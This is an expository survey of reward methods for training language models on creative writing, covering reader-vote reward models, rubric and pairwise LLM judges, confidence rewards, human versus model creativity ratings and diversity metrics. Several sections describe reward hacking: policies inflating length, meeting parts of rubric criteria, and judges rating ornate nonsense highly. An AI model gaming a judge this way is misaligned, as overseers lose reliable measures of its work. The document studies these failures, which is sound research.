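Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the reader prefers A. The chance is 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

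Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, applied this to fiction. They took 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts and treated upvotes as readers' choices. Because older posts have had more time to collect votes, they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Without this correction, a small reward model plateaued at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

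The best reward model agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted LLM judges, scored 73%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Stronger models have come out since. A reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing scored only 72%.

The reward model did much worse on stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues used it to select the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people preferred the higher-scoring one only 56.4% of the time. On four of five other tests, made up largely of edited drafts by language models, its accuracy was between 47% and 54%. This matters because the text a reward model scores during training is written by a language model.

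A reward model can narrow a policy's stories even if it predicts readers perfectly. Under the formula above, $e^{r_A-r_B}$ equals the odds that a reader prefers A. Putting this into the exact solution of the usual training objective gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a family tale to a comedy, so the odds are 1.5, and the reference model writes both equally often. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy writes them in the ratio 60 to 40, which matches the readers' preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the odds are raised to the power of 20, and the policy writes the family tale about 3,300 times as often as the comedy.

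Fein and colleagues also looked for features that predict which story wins. Warm depictions of close family relationships counted in a story's favour, while the strongest feature against a story was first-person narration with a sustained focus on the narrator. These features predicted only 61.2% of choices, so the preference is weak. But training could turn it into something close to a rule, which would favour the story about the grandmother's house over both the one told in letters and the one narrated by a lock.

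### Criteria and comparisons

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as whether the plot makes sense. An LLM judge scores each output against the rubric, and that score becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested this method in medicine and science, and Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried it on short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps, and some began to include stray symbols or bits of other languages.

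Policies can also exploit the wording of a rubric. Scale Labs found, again in medicine and science, that policies learned to meet only part of a compound criterion, and that stronger judges reduced this but did not eliminate it. The originality criterion in *Rubric Curriculum RL* requires "fresh ideas, unique imagery, or unexpected developments", so a policy might satisfy it by adding a single odd image to an ordinary story.

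Motwani and colleagues changed two things. Instead of scoring stories one at a time, the judge compares them in pairs. The judge is a frozen copy of the model before training, on the theory that a model can recognise a better story than it can usually write. For each criterion, a story's reward is its win rate against the other stories in its group:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise.

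They also changed the criteria during training. The policy starts with a single criterion, following the prompt, and gets a new one every 100 steps until there are 13. Plot is added second and originality last. The newest criterion always has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. They chose 100-step intervals because, when they trained models on one criterion each, the stories got worse overall after about step 100, even though the models kept improving on their criterion.

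The table shows the two changes separately for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate is against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as judge. The last column gives the policy's entropy as a percentage of its starting level.

| Criteria | How the judge works | Win rate | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Scores | 57.5% | 73% |
| Changing | Scores | 55.7% | – |
| Fixed | Comparisons | 69.6% | 83% (within 300 steps) |
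| Changing | Comparisons | 73.9% | 93% |

Most of the gain in quality came from the comparisons. Changing the criteria added about four points here and only one on a second benchmark, but it seems to have helped entropy more. The full method kept improving past 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

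This is good evidence of better stories, but weaker evidence that the method avoids narrowing. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice of each next word is, so a policy could keep entropy high while telling the same plot in different words. The starting model had also already been through post-training, so the method preserved whatever variety was left after that.

Motwani and colleagues give a reason why a model that learns from its own judgements needs variety. If the judge picks the better of two stories, the expected gain in quality is the average quality difference between them multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, where accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more. With an average difference of 0.2 and an accuracy of 70%, the gain is 0.04. If all the stories become equally good, the gain is zero and the model has nothing left to learn from. However, the stories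 only need to vary in quality, so eight versions of the same plot, some good and some bad, would work just as well as eight different plots.

Pairwise comparisons can hide how much stories differ in quality. If the judge consistently ranks four stories in the same order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. Small preferences therefore count as much as large ones, a problem that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO also causes. Comparisons also require more judgments, since eight stories need 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 for all 13 criteria.

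A less compute-intensive version compares each output with only one other. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, used it to train models to answer in character, without first training a reward model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because LLM judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. If the two verdicts disagree, the program drops both answers from training. Otherwise, the loser gets a fixed penalty and the winner gets a reward that shrinks with its length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest winner gets half the reward.

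Training with comparisons made the answers better but also more alike. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct clusters among the answers fell from 3.28 before training to 1.84. With ordinary GRPO, which uses scores, it fell to 1.98. Adding a reward for diversity raised the number only to 2.27. So comparisons alone don't preserve variety, at least in this task.

### Adding checks on instructions

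A reward model can give a high score to writing that doesn't follow the request. In one example from *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user wants a slogan of no more than 15 words, but the reward model scores a 16-word slogan slightly higher than one within the limit. *RLMR* therefore uses a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices to score the writing, and a second model to list the prompt's requirements and check whether the text meets all of them.

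If a text fails the check, the program deducts a penalty $\delta$ that is large enough to put it below the group's average:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $k$ is the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among those that fail, and $\gamma$ is the smallest allowed gap below the average.

In the earlier group, two family tales scored 9 and 7, a comedy scored 5 and a story in letters scored 3. Suppose the prompt sets a limit of 300 words and the best family tale exceeds it. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the penalty is about 4.67, which lowers that tale's score to 4.33 and the group average to 4.83. Training now discourages the tale, and the comedy moves from just below the average to just above it. If the story in letters had been the only one within the limit, the penalty would have been 14, and training would have reinforced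 only that story, which had the lowest score before the penalty.

The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate is how often Claude Opus 4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to the one experts had chosen as the best from six strong models.

| Reward | Writing score (of 10) | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
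| Writing only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Trained on the writing reward alone, the policy learned to write longer texts, which grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. RLMR mostly prevented this. But some of its lead over the simple average came from a separate step that discards groups that provide little training signal, such as those in which every text fails the check. Without that step, its writing score was 7.34.

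Liao and colleagues report that RLMR won 72.75% of comparisons by expert evaluators, but its outright win rates were lower. On 200 prompts, it beat the model trained only on the writing score 45.5% of the time and the simple average 33.5% of the time, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties. The 72.75% figure equals 45.5 plus half of the remaining 54.5. If they calculated it that way, they counted every comparison RLMR didn't win as a tie, which would be correct only if RLMR never lost.

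This reward does not favour variety, and the checks help only when the prompt contains requirements to check. For a request like "Write a story", RLMR is little more than an ordinary reward model, so it would probably not reduce how often lighthouses appear.

### The model's own confidence

A language model gives a probability to every word it writes, so it can supply a reward without a judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues applied this idea to writing after it had worked in mathematics. They fine-tuned a model on examples of good writing and froze a copy. The reward for a new text is the average log-probability that the frozen copy gives to the words in that text.

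An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so a policy maximises this reward by always choosing the most probable word. If each kind of story about the lost key counts as a single choice, a policy that starts with 40% family tales ends up writing only family tales. A KL penalty reduces this narrowing but doesn't prevent it. With the frozen copy as the reference model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, a starting mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% becomes about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, about 96% of the stories are family tales.

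Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias. They also had three language models mark the best sentences in a large set of texts. The confidence reward gave those sentences slightly lower average scores than ordinary ones (−1.11 versus −1.08).

Their correction uses the model from before fine-tuning as well. If $\pi_s$ is a word's probability after fine-tuning and $\pi_b$ its probability before, the new reward is

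$$\log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}.$$

The paper uses $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$. A word with a probability of 90% both before and after fine-tuning scores −0.11, and one that stays at 20% scores −1.61. A word that fine-tuning has raised from 5% to 20% gets a bonus of 2.66 on top of the −1.61, for a total of 1.05. The factor $(1-\pi_s)^\lambda$ keeps the bonus small for words that are already nearly certain.

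With this correction, the marked sentences scored higher than ordinary ones (−0.80 against −0.93). Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of literature and the arts. The model scored 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 with the plain confidence reward and 67.8 with the corrected one. Entropy still fell during training, though more slowly.

Wang and colleagues also give a derivation meant to show that the correction favours diverse text, but it isn't convincing. They assume the correction is always positive, when it is negative for any word that fine-tuning made less likely. Their definition of diversity is also based on changes in confidence within one text, which are weak evidence of whether two texts differ.

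The correction rewards whatever is typical of the examples. If those were full of lighthouses, "lighthouse" would get the bonus. Unusual wording scores badly unless the examples made it more likely. A word whose probability is 1% both before and after fine-tuning scores −4.61, and one whose probability fine-tuning lowered from 5% to 1% scores about −9.3.

### What each score needs and misses

| Source of the score | What it needs | What it tends to miss | How a policy can exploit it |
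|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' choices | Tens of thousands of pairs or more | Minority tastes and unfamiliar kinds of story | Length and other quirks of the data |
| Rubric | Written criteria and a competent judge | Merits that nobody listed | Meeting part of a criterion, or fooling the judge |
| Writing score with checks | Readers' choices and a model to check instructions | Variety, and anything the prompt leaves open | Quirks of the writing score that break no instruction |
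| Model's confidence | Good examples for fine-tuning | Good wording that the model finds improbable | Stock phrases |

The confidence reward is the cheapest of these but also the most directly opposed to novelty. A rubric is the easiest to change, since a developer can simply write another criterion, whereas a reward model needs new data. That makes rubrics the natural place to test whether a reward that changes can avoid the problems of a fixed one. (Whether any of these scores agrees with people's judgements of creativity is a separate matter.)

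### Do changing criteria answer the objection to fixed objectives?

The conference summary of *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the changing criteria as a "moving target" that makes cheating much harder, and the results mostly support this. But Lehman and Stanley objected that a search can miss its goal even without cheating, because it rejects stepping stones that don't yet look good.

The method only partly answers that objection. Motwani and colleagues write all 13 criteria before training and never drop any, so the policy is eventually scored on the full rubric. The schedule only determines when each criterion starts to count. The planned order doesn't seem to matter much, either. Three random orders, with win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%, did at least as well as the planned one on the main benchmark, although two of them did worse on the second benchmark.

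Suppose a clumsy story told from inside the lock wins every comparison on originality and loses all the others. If the rubric leaves out originality, the story's reward is zero, the lowest possible. Giving originality half the weight raises the reward to 0.5, which is always the average win rate in a group, so training makes stories like it neither more nor less likely. If the story also wins a few comparisons on atmosphere or voice, training makes such stories more likely, which probably wouldn't happen with a single score for overall quality.

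That is an advantage, but in the main experiment it came after 1,200 of the 1,300 steps. By then the policy might have stopped writing such stories, and there is no archive to recover them from. If originality came first, the story would get the full reward for 100 steps, but the weight on originality would then shrink to one part in 24 by the end.

Criteria that change in response to what the policy writes would come closer to answering the objection. Motwani and colleagues mention one such method, EVOLM, which trains a model to write new rubrics as the policy changes. This model could add a criterion that no developer had thought of, but it would still need a basis for rewarding a story that loses to others on every existing criterion.

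## Whether automatic scores track creative value

The four views first disagree about whether any automatic score of quality roughly matches people's judgement. Much of the evidence for new methods depends on the answer, because a language model did the scoring. For example, the novelty gains that Chen and colleagues report are differences between scores from one language model. Testing such scores requires a human standard to compare them with.

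### The human standard

Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She considers a work creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries (2019), describes how researchers collect works made for the same or a similar task and have experts in the field rate how creative each work is compared with the others. The experts work alone, see the works in different random orders, and get no training and no definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, the researchers use them as the measure of creativity.

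Human raters often agree closely. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, had 13 writers, teachers and psychologists rate stories and poems that American eighth-graders had written for many different assignments. The reliability of the ratings was 0.94 for the stories and 0.87 for the poems, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

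These figures describe the average of all 13 ratings, which is much steadier than any one judge. If the ratings of two judges have a correlation of $\bar r$ on average, and the judges use the scale in much the same way, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

A reliability of 0.94 among 13 judges implies a correlation of about 0.55 between any two of them on average, and 0.87 implies about 0.34. Baer and colleagues also checked three random pairs of judges for each kind of writing and found higher average correlations, 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems. Those pairs may have been unusually like-minded.

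The formula also explains why, in a result Cseh and Jeffries describe, 106 college students rating about 200 poems had a reliability of 0.94, while ten expert poets had only 0.83. The students' figure was higher because there were more of them. With only ten students, it fell to 0.53. The ratings of two poets therefore correlated at about 0.33, and those of two students at only about 0.10. Expertise matters less for some works than for others. Novices agree with experts more about short stories than about poems, and Amabile found no clear advantage for artists in rating collages.

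High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Baer and colleagues say that the technique rests on the belief that experts can recognise creativity, and that without this no assessment of creativity would mean anything. That seems fair for the schoolchildren's work they tested, which they call "garden-variety" creativity. But critics who all dismissed Van Gogh would also have agreed closely with one another. The schoolchildren also varied widely in ability, which probably made it easier for the experts to agree.

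### Language models as judges

Tutone and colleagues compared human ratings of their 200 short stories with an LLM judge's ratings. People wrote half of the stories, which came from r/WritingPrompts, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each. The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people from outside universities. They rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written it. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, used the same scale and rated one quality at a time, so that a high mark for fluency wouldn't affect its mark for originality. The table gives some of the averages.

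| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference in creativity between the human-written and AI-written stories. Llama, the automated judge, gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities. It favoured machine-written text in general, not just its own work, since it wrote none of these stories.

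This score would be useless as a reward, because if every story in a group gets a 5, no story is above the average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

The judge did give different scores to some of the human stories, so Tutone and colleagues checked whether it ranked them as people did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Of the 11 qualities, elaboration had the highest correlation, at 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge gave most of the human stories a 5 for creativity too, so many pairs were tied. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on the order of about 62% of pairs.

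The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different. They rose mainly with elaboration and had no relation to surprise. The judge tended to give lower novelty and originality scores to stories whose wording was harder for it to predict. A reward for originality should, if anything, favor less predictable wording, although clumsy sentences are also hard to predict.

These numbers warrant some caution. Much stronger judges than Llama 3.3 are available. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and the noise from so few ratings would lower the correlation with even a perfect judge. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, and this might have hidden some of the differences between human and machine prose.

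Studies with more judges also find weak to moderate agreement. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models and five people rate 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. The average Spearman correlation (usually somewhat higher than Kendall's) for creativity was 0.34 for human texts and 0.20 for GPT-3.5 texts. For originality it was about 0.40 for both, and for attractiveness only 0.07. Showing a model some rated examples, letting three models vote, or having models debate did not consistently improve the results. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026), a study of very short fiction, concludes that language models can't replace human judges but can offer a useful first opinion.

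### What people and models count as creative

People and models may disagree partly because they judge ideas by different standards. Earlier research identified 26 standards that people apply to creative ideas, from originality to brand name. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models how important each standard was. On average, the models treated 17 of them as important. These included every standard about novelty, but only one of the five about a product's social or commercial context.

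The six models then rated 1,103 ideas that people had proposed for workplace problems and for saving water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained evaluators. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. The two models that recognised the most standards did best, though with only six models, this pattern could have other causes. Because the models differ, a developer who switches judges may also change which ideas get rewarded.

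In their last study, Lyu and colleagues added one sentence of context to descriptions of 15 products from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. People's creativity ratings rose by 0.33 points when the sentence was about how fashionable the product was, and by 0.29 when it was about a prestigious brand. The models' ratings rose by 0.01 in both cases.

The models were not clearly wrong here. A brand name doesn't make a product original or effective, so scores that don't depend on it may be fairer than the human judgments they differ from. But Csikszentmihalyi holds that a work's reception is part of what makes it creative, and on that view a model given only the work lacks some of the evidence. This probably matters less for stories without an author's name.

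Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a mistake that is harder to defend, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He had OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rate the literary quality of variations on a simple text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig added words from categories such as body parts, film noir and technical jargon until almost no meaning was left. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

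The report gives no scores or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, replied that people may not be so different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. He is surely right that people can admire empty prose, but a policy in training can submit writing to the same judge many thousands of times and repeat whatever scores well, which no author can do with an editor. Shevlin thinks the weakness could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation".

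Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the correction covered those phrases but left the underlying preference for nonsense, which later models still showed.

### Stated and unstated preferences

A developer might hope to fix such faults with a better rubric. Spangher and colleagues tested how much of people's taste written criteria can capture, using 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts. The judgements were choices people had already made in seven fields, such as readers' votes for stories, editors' picks for magazines, and programmers' decisions to accept code changes. The researchers turned these choices into 42 prediction tasks.

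For each task, they compared programs, rubrics and a model trained directly on people's choices. The programs check, for example, whether code passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged. The rubrics add written criteria that a language model applies, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, learns from the texts and the choices, and can also use the scores from the programs and rubrics.

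To compare them, Spangher and colleagues used the chance that a method scores a random preferred text above a random text that people passed over. This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{stated}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{trained}}-0.5}$$

where "stated" means the programs and rubrics together. For votes on r/WritingPrompts, the two AUCs are 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is preference that a model can learn from examples but that no criterion expresses.

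| Field or task | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|
| Code, overall | at least 85% |
| Code, individual tasks | 72–92% |
| Creative writing | 61–66% |
| Readers' votes for stories | 57% |
| Best-of lists of stories | 100% |
| Votes for jokes on Reddit | about 85% |

The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where stated criteria capture 61% to 85%. Elsewhere, the paper calls humour highly articulable and gives a figure of about 85% for Reddit jokes. Both descriptions can be true if those jokes are at the top of the range, but then 85% is too high for humour as a whole. For humour, programs alone capture only about a third of what programs and rubrics capture together, the lowest proportion in any of the seven fields.

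The rubrics may not have been good enough. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to search for criteria. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that further searching would not raise it above 0.668. A perfect judge would add at most about 0.03. However, no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might think of criteria that the automatic methods missed.

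The trained model might also have learned clues unrelated to taste, such as signs of when a story was posted. Correcting for them lowered its AUC on the Reddit stories by about 0.05. If the AUC for stated criteria stayed the same, their share would rise from 57% to about 69%. The gap is therefore probably real but may be smaller than it first appears.

The 100% for best-of lists means that the trained model learned nothing about the editors' choices beyond what the criteria covered. It doesn't mean that a rubric can replace an editor, because choices by editors and juries were often the hardest to predict, and both methods may have missed most of what the editors saw.

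Two people read some of the texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the stated criteria. They mentioned clear writing, twists, and new ideas or styles, but often found it hard to describe these qualities further. Adding "novelty" to a rubric therefore gives the judge little help in recognising it.

### What selecting on stated criteria loses

Training a policy towards a rubric may neglect the parts of people's taste that the rubric doesn't state. Spangher and colleagues had three small models write 18 answers to each prompt in a set, and added some answers written by people. They then ranked each pool twice, once by stated criteria and once with the trained model. The trained model's top-ranked answer came at about the 70th percentile on the stated criteria, while the top answer on the stated criteria came at only about the 60th percentile with the trained model. Choosing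 by the stated criteria therefore lost more on unstated preference than choosing by the trained model lost on the stated criteria.

For a prompt asking for a story about a necromancer, the stated criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest, and half of that scene was dialogue. The trained model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue highest. Each method ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22. Across all 7,236 generated stories, the stated criteria gave higher scores for rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

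This is suggestive, but part of the asymmetry comes from the setup. The trained model receives the scores on the stated criteria as input, so the stories it rates highest are likely to do fairly well on those criteria. Spangher and colleagues did not ask people which of the generated stories they preferred, and they left a training run for future work.

The evidence from human-written stories is firmer because readers had already voted on them. Among stories for the same prompt, the trained model chose a reader-favoured story 6.1 percentage points more often than selection by the stated criteria did. Where the two methods disagreed, the trained model's choice matched readers' votes about 1.5 times as often as the other choice.

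### The case for automatic scores

These results also help the case for automation, because a developer doesn't need to explain what makes a narrator's voice convincing if a reward model can learn it from examples. The trained model in this study is small, and larger models with more data would presumably learn more.

Experts also disagree with one another, so it is unfair to expect perfect agreement from a model. If two poets' ratings correlate at 0.33, the formula's assumptions imply that one poet's ratings would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of nine others. Lyu and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.50, between models and people. The comparison is rough, because they studied practical ideas rather than poems and used three evaluators rather than nine. But it suggests that an LLM judge might be about as useful as a single expert on some ordinary work, at a tiny fraction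 of the cost.

Automatic judges can also be very consistent. *SAGE*, a system for judging literature (unrelated to the reasoning method of the same name), has language models score stories for cultural, psychological and philosophical depth over several rounds. Its developers, Wang and Zhou, tested it on 50 classics, 30 pulp stories and 20 stories by language models, and report "measurement-grade reliability". Scores for the three kinds of depth correlated with each other at about 0.65 to 0.68, which they take as a sign that the scores measure different qualities, but a single overall impression of each story could produce much the same pattern. A model that recognises a classic may also score it on its reputation.

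### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Reliability means that judges give consistent scores. Validity means that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Judges can be reliable without being valid if they share a mistake, and a small model of scoring shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose judge $j$ gives story $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q$ is the story's real quality, $b$ is something irrelevant that all the judges like, such as ornate prose, and $e$ is the judge's own random error. Let the three be unrelated, each with a variance of 1.

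Any two judges' scores then have a correlation of 2/3, because they share two of their three parts. By the earlier formula, the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.95, higher than the 13 experts' reliability on stories. Yet its correlation with real quality is only 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a single judge. Even an infinite number of judges would reach only 0.71, because averaging removes their random errors but not the error they share.

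Language models seem to make many of the same mistakes. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the average of six models matched people slightly less well than the best single model did (0.50 against 0.52). Modarres and colleagues found no consistent benefit from voting either. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging should have helped noticeably, as it does with poets.

Amabile defines a work as creative when suitable experts agree that it is, so by her definition those experts can't share a mistake about its creativity. This may seem too convenient, since experts may share mistakes as LLM judges may, but it gives automatic scores a definite target. If five LLM judges agree with one another but disagree with the experts, the LLM judges are wrong by this standard.

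### Unusual work and work made to please the judge

A score can match people's ratings fairly well in a test and still fail in training, partly because the stories in training are more alike in quality. In the example, suppose the variance in quality among one model's stories is a tenth of the variance in the test, while the two kinds of error stay the same. A single judge's correlation with quality then falls from 0.58 to 0.22. This may be one reason the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes did so much worse on stories by language models.

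Picking the highest scores also selects for large scoring errors. In the original example, if the contributions of quality, ornate prose and luck each follow a bell curve, a story that scores 3 points above average gets, on average, only 1 of those points from quality and the other 2 from ornate prose and luck.

Reward hacking makes this worse, and an ordinary test may not detect it. Hardly any human stories contain sentences like Heilig's nonsense, so a judge that scores such sentences highly could still do well on a test of human stories. The test would also have to include the policy's writing after training, with new human ratings.

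Reward models may also misjudge work without precedent. For a story told from inside the lock, a reward model has to estimate value based on stories that are similar in other ways, and it might treat the story as a first-person tale with too little plot. If Llama's scoring is typical, unfamiliar wording could also lower the story's score.

Experts might also misjudge such a story at first, but they can argue about it and come to understand it. A reward model will give it the same score until developers retrain it. It is hard to measure how often a reward model would undervalue such work, because the natural test cases are works that critics first rejected and later admired. These are now famous, and a language model has probably read the later verdicts.

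## Whether diversity can be measured well enough to be rewarded

Even a perfect quality score wouldn't prevent narrowing, because it rates each story on its own. Most proposed remedies therefore add a measure of how much stories differ. Opinions also differ on whether such a measure is good enough to train on. If it misses differences that readers care about, the case for human selectors gets stronger.

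### Four measures and two sets of stories

Suppose set A contains two plots about a lost key, each told twice in completely different words, and set B contains four different plots told in similar words. Most readers would call set B more varied, but two of the four common measures rank set A higher.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 97% | 88% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.67 | 0.60 |
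| Vendi score | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Distinct answers | 2 | 4 |

The diversity measure that needs the least computation divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number. "The key opened the door" and "Her key unlocked the gate" contain eight two-word sequences, all different, so they score 100%. In "The key opened the door" and "The key opened the grave", only five of the eight are distinct, so they score 63%. The first pair scores higher even though it describes much the same event twice and the second pair could begin two very different stories.

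Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the similarity of two stories' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. Set A contains two tellings of each of two plots. If tellings of the same plot have a similarity of 1 and tellings of different plots have a similarity of 0, four of the six pairs are at a distance of 1, and the average is 0.67. If every pair in set B has a similarity of 0.4, its average is 0.60. Set A scores higher because its two plots are so far apart, even though half its stories are redundant.

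Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where researchers calculate an effective number of species. They put the similarities between $n$ items in a table $K$ and compute

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These add up to 1, and the more evenly they divide it, the higher the score. It ranges from 1 for $n$ copies to $n$ for $n$ completely different items. Set A has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so it counts as two stories. Set B has 0.55 and three of 0.15, so it counts as 3.3.

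Friedman and Dieng also point out that average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a policy's output is split evenly among completely different kinds of story, going from 50 kinds to 100 raises the average distance only from 0.98 to 0.99 but doubles the Vendi score.

But the Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarity scores used to calculate it. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, even answers that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, partly because they answered the same request. Four answers expressing four different ideas would then get a Vendi score of about 2.2.

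Such reversals also happen with real models. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of OLMo scored higher than its base model for distinct word sequences in stories (0.80 against 0.23) but had a lower mean embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54). A developer who checked only the wording would conclude that post-training had more than tripled diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics. Metaphors about time were the least diverse topic by the average distance between answers from the same model, but among the most diverse by two measures of how many directions the answers varied in, one of them closely related to the Vendi score. Most answers were close to "time is a river", but the small differences between them went in many directions.

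### Counting distinct answers

The fourth measure, from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. This criterion is closer to what readers want than any distance measure, but it requires judging what benefits a reader.

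To automate that judgement, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program then goes through a model's answers in order, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Errors of this size matter because if the classifier had an independent one-in-five chance of missing each true match, ten tellings of a single plot would count as about two distinct stories on average.

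Counts based on labels also depend on which answers are included. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each of 750 answers compared time to, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Some answers offered several metaphors, however, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

### How well the measures pass tests

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) tests 21 measures on three components of diversity. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the items are spread among them, and disparity is how different the kinds are. Variety falls if a policy stops writing stories told through letters, but only balance falls if it still writes them and writes far more family tales.

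Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one component of diversity at a time, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure did so reliably for all three components. The best one, which first links the items into a network, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, because several alternatives beat it on every component. The results for mean pairwise distance also changed a good deal with the embedding model.

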